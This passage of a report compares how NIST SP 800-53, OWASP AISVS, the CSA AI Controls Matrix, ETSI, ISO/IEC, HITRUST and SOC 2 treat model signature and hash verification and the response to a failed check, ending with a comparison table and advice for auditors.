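Including SI-7(5) in the overlay would extend automated response to many more systems. The outline assumes that organisations already follow NIST's moderate baseline, a standard set of controls for systems where a failure would do serious but not severe harm, but Open Security Architecture lists automated response only in the high baseline.

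NIST planned to publish the first drafts by mid-2026 and final versions in 2027. It renamed the project on 20 October 2026, but NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed the January outline as the newest document. Auditors therefore have no finished overlay to apply.

### OWASP and the Cloud Security Alliance

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* has the clearest technical requirement. The latest stable release, version 1.0, has three levels of requirements, with level 1 meant for every AI system. At that level, the April 2026 draft of the chapter on model changes requires organisations to sign all model files, including configurations and tokenizers. They must check signatures and hashes at admission and on load, and reject any file that is unsigned, altered or mismatched.

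Elsewhere in the draft, Level 2 requires an unchangeable record of every model change, including the time, the person, the model's hash or signature, and the state before and after. Level 3 lets pre-designated people override a failed validation if they document a business reason. That rule appears among the safety and security tests, and the signature requirement has no such exception. An organisation that allows overrides of failed signatures should explain the practice to an auditor who applies the standard strictly.

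OWASP says AISVS is not a governance framework, so it is more useful for rejecting a model that fails verification than for deciding who should investigate the failure.

The current version (1.1) of the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix has a control that requires a secure development process. Under the guidelines for auditing model producers, that process includes signed weights that are validated before deployment, although the control's own text does not contain the signing requirement. The logging guidelines go further than most standards on the response, calling for monitoring for model tampering, alerts to the right people and evidence of timely action.

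### General security and AI standards

ETSI EN 304 223, a European baseline for AI security, requires developers who share model components to publish hashes so that recipients can verify the components. It also requires incident and recovery plans. These requirements give the customer a hash to compare, but no procedure for handling a mismatch.

ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security management in general. Its controls on logging, software changes, incident response and evidence collection all apply to a failed model check, but none mentions model checks specifically. HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies security programmes, links its rule on model changes to clauses in ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, on verifying, validating and deploying AI systems. Those clauses are broad enough to include a signature check, but an organisation could also meet them with accuracy tests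 alone.

HITRUST's own requirement is more specific. Organisations must check the hashes or signatures of downloaded models, software packages, datasets and tools before use, where applicable. HITRUST says this is meant to keep unsafe assets out of the AI system.

SOC 2 measures a company against broad criteria and lets it choose the controls. The mapping *SI-07 Software And Information Integrity* links SI-7 to criteria such as CC6.6, which covers threats from outside the system. CC6.8, on unauthorised or malicious software, and the CC7 criteria on incident response are also relevant.

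| Standard | Version | Does it require the check? | Does it require a response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-53, SI-7 | Release 5.2.0 | yes, if the organisation includes models | yes, but the organisation chooses it |
| NIST AI overlays | January 2026 outline | proposed | proposed |
| OWASP AISVS | 1.0 | yes | yes, rejection of the model |
| AI Controls Matrix | 1.1 | in the auditors' guidance | alerts and timely action |
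| ETSI EN 304 223 | 2.1.1 | producers must publish hashes | general incident handling |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | 2022 | no | general incident handling |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | general verification only | general incident handling |
| SOC 2 | 2017 criteria, with guidance revised in 2022 | no specific check | general incident handling |

The versions listed for ETSI, ISO/IEC and SOC 2 are worth confirming with their publishers before an audit.

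A supplier can hold ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 certificates and a clean SOC 2 report without verifying a model's signature. A customer who depends on that check should ask whether the SOC 2 report lists it among the tested controls, and request the result of the supplier's latest test with an altered model.
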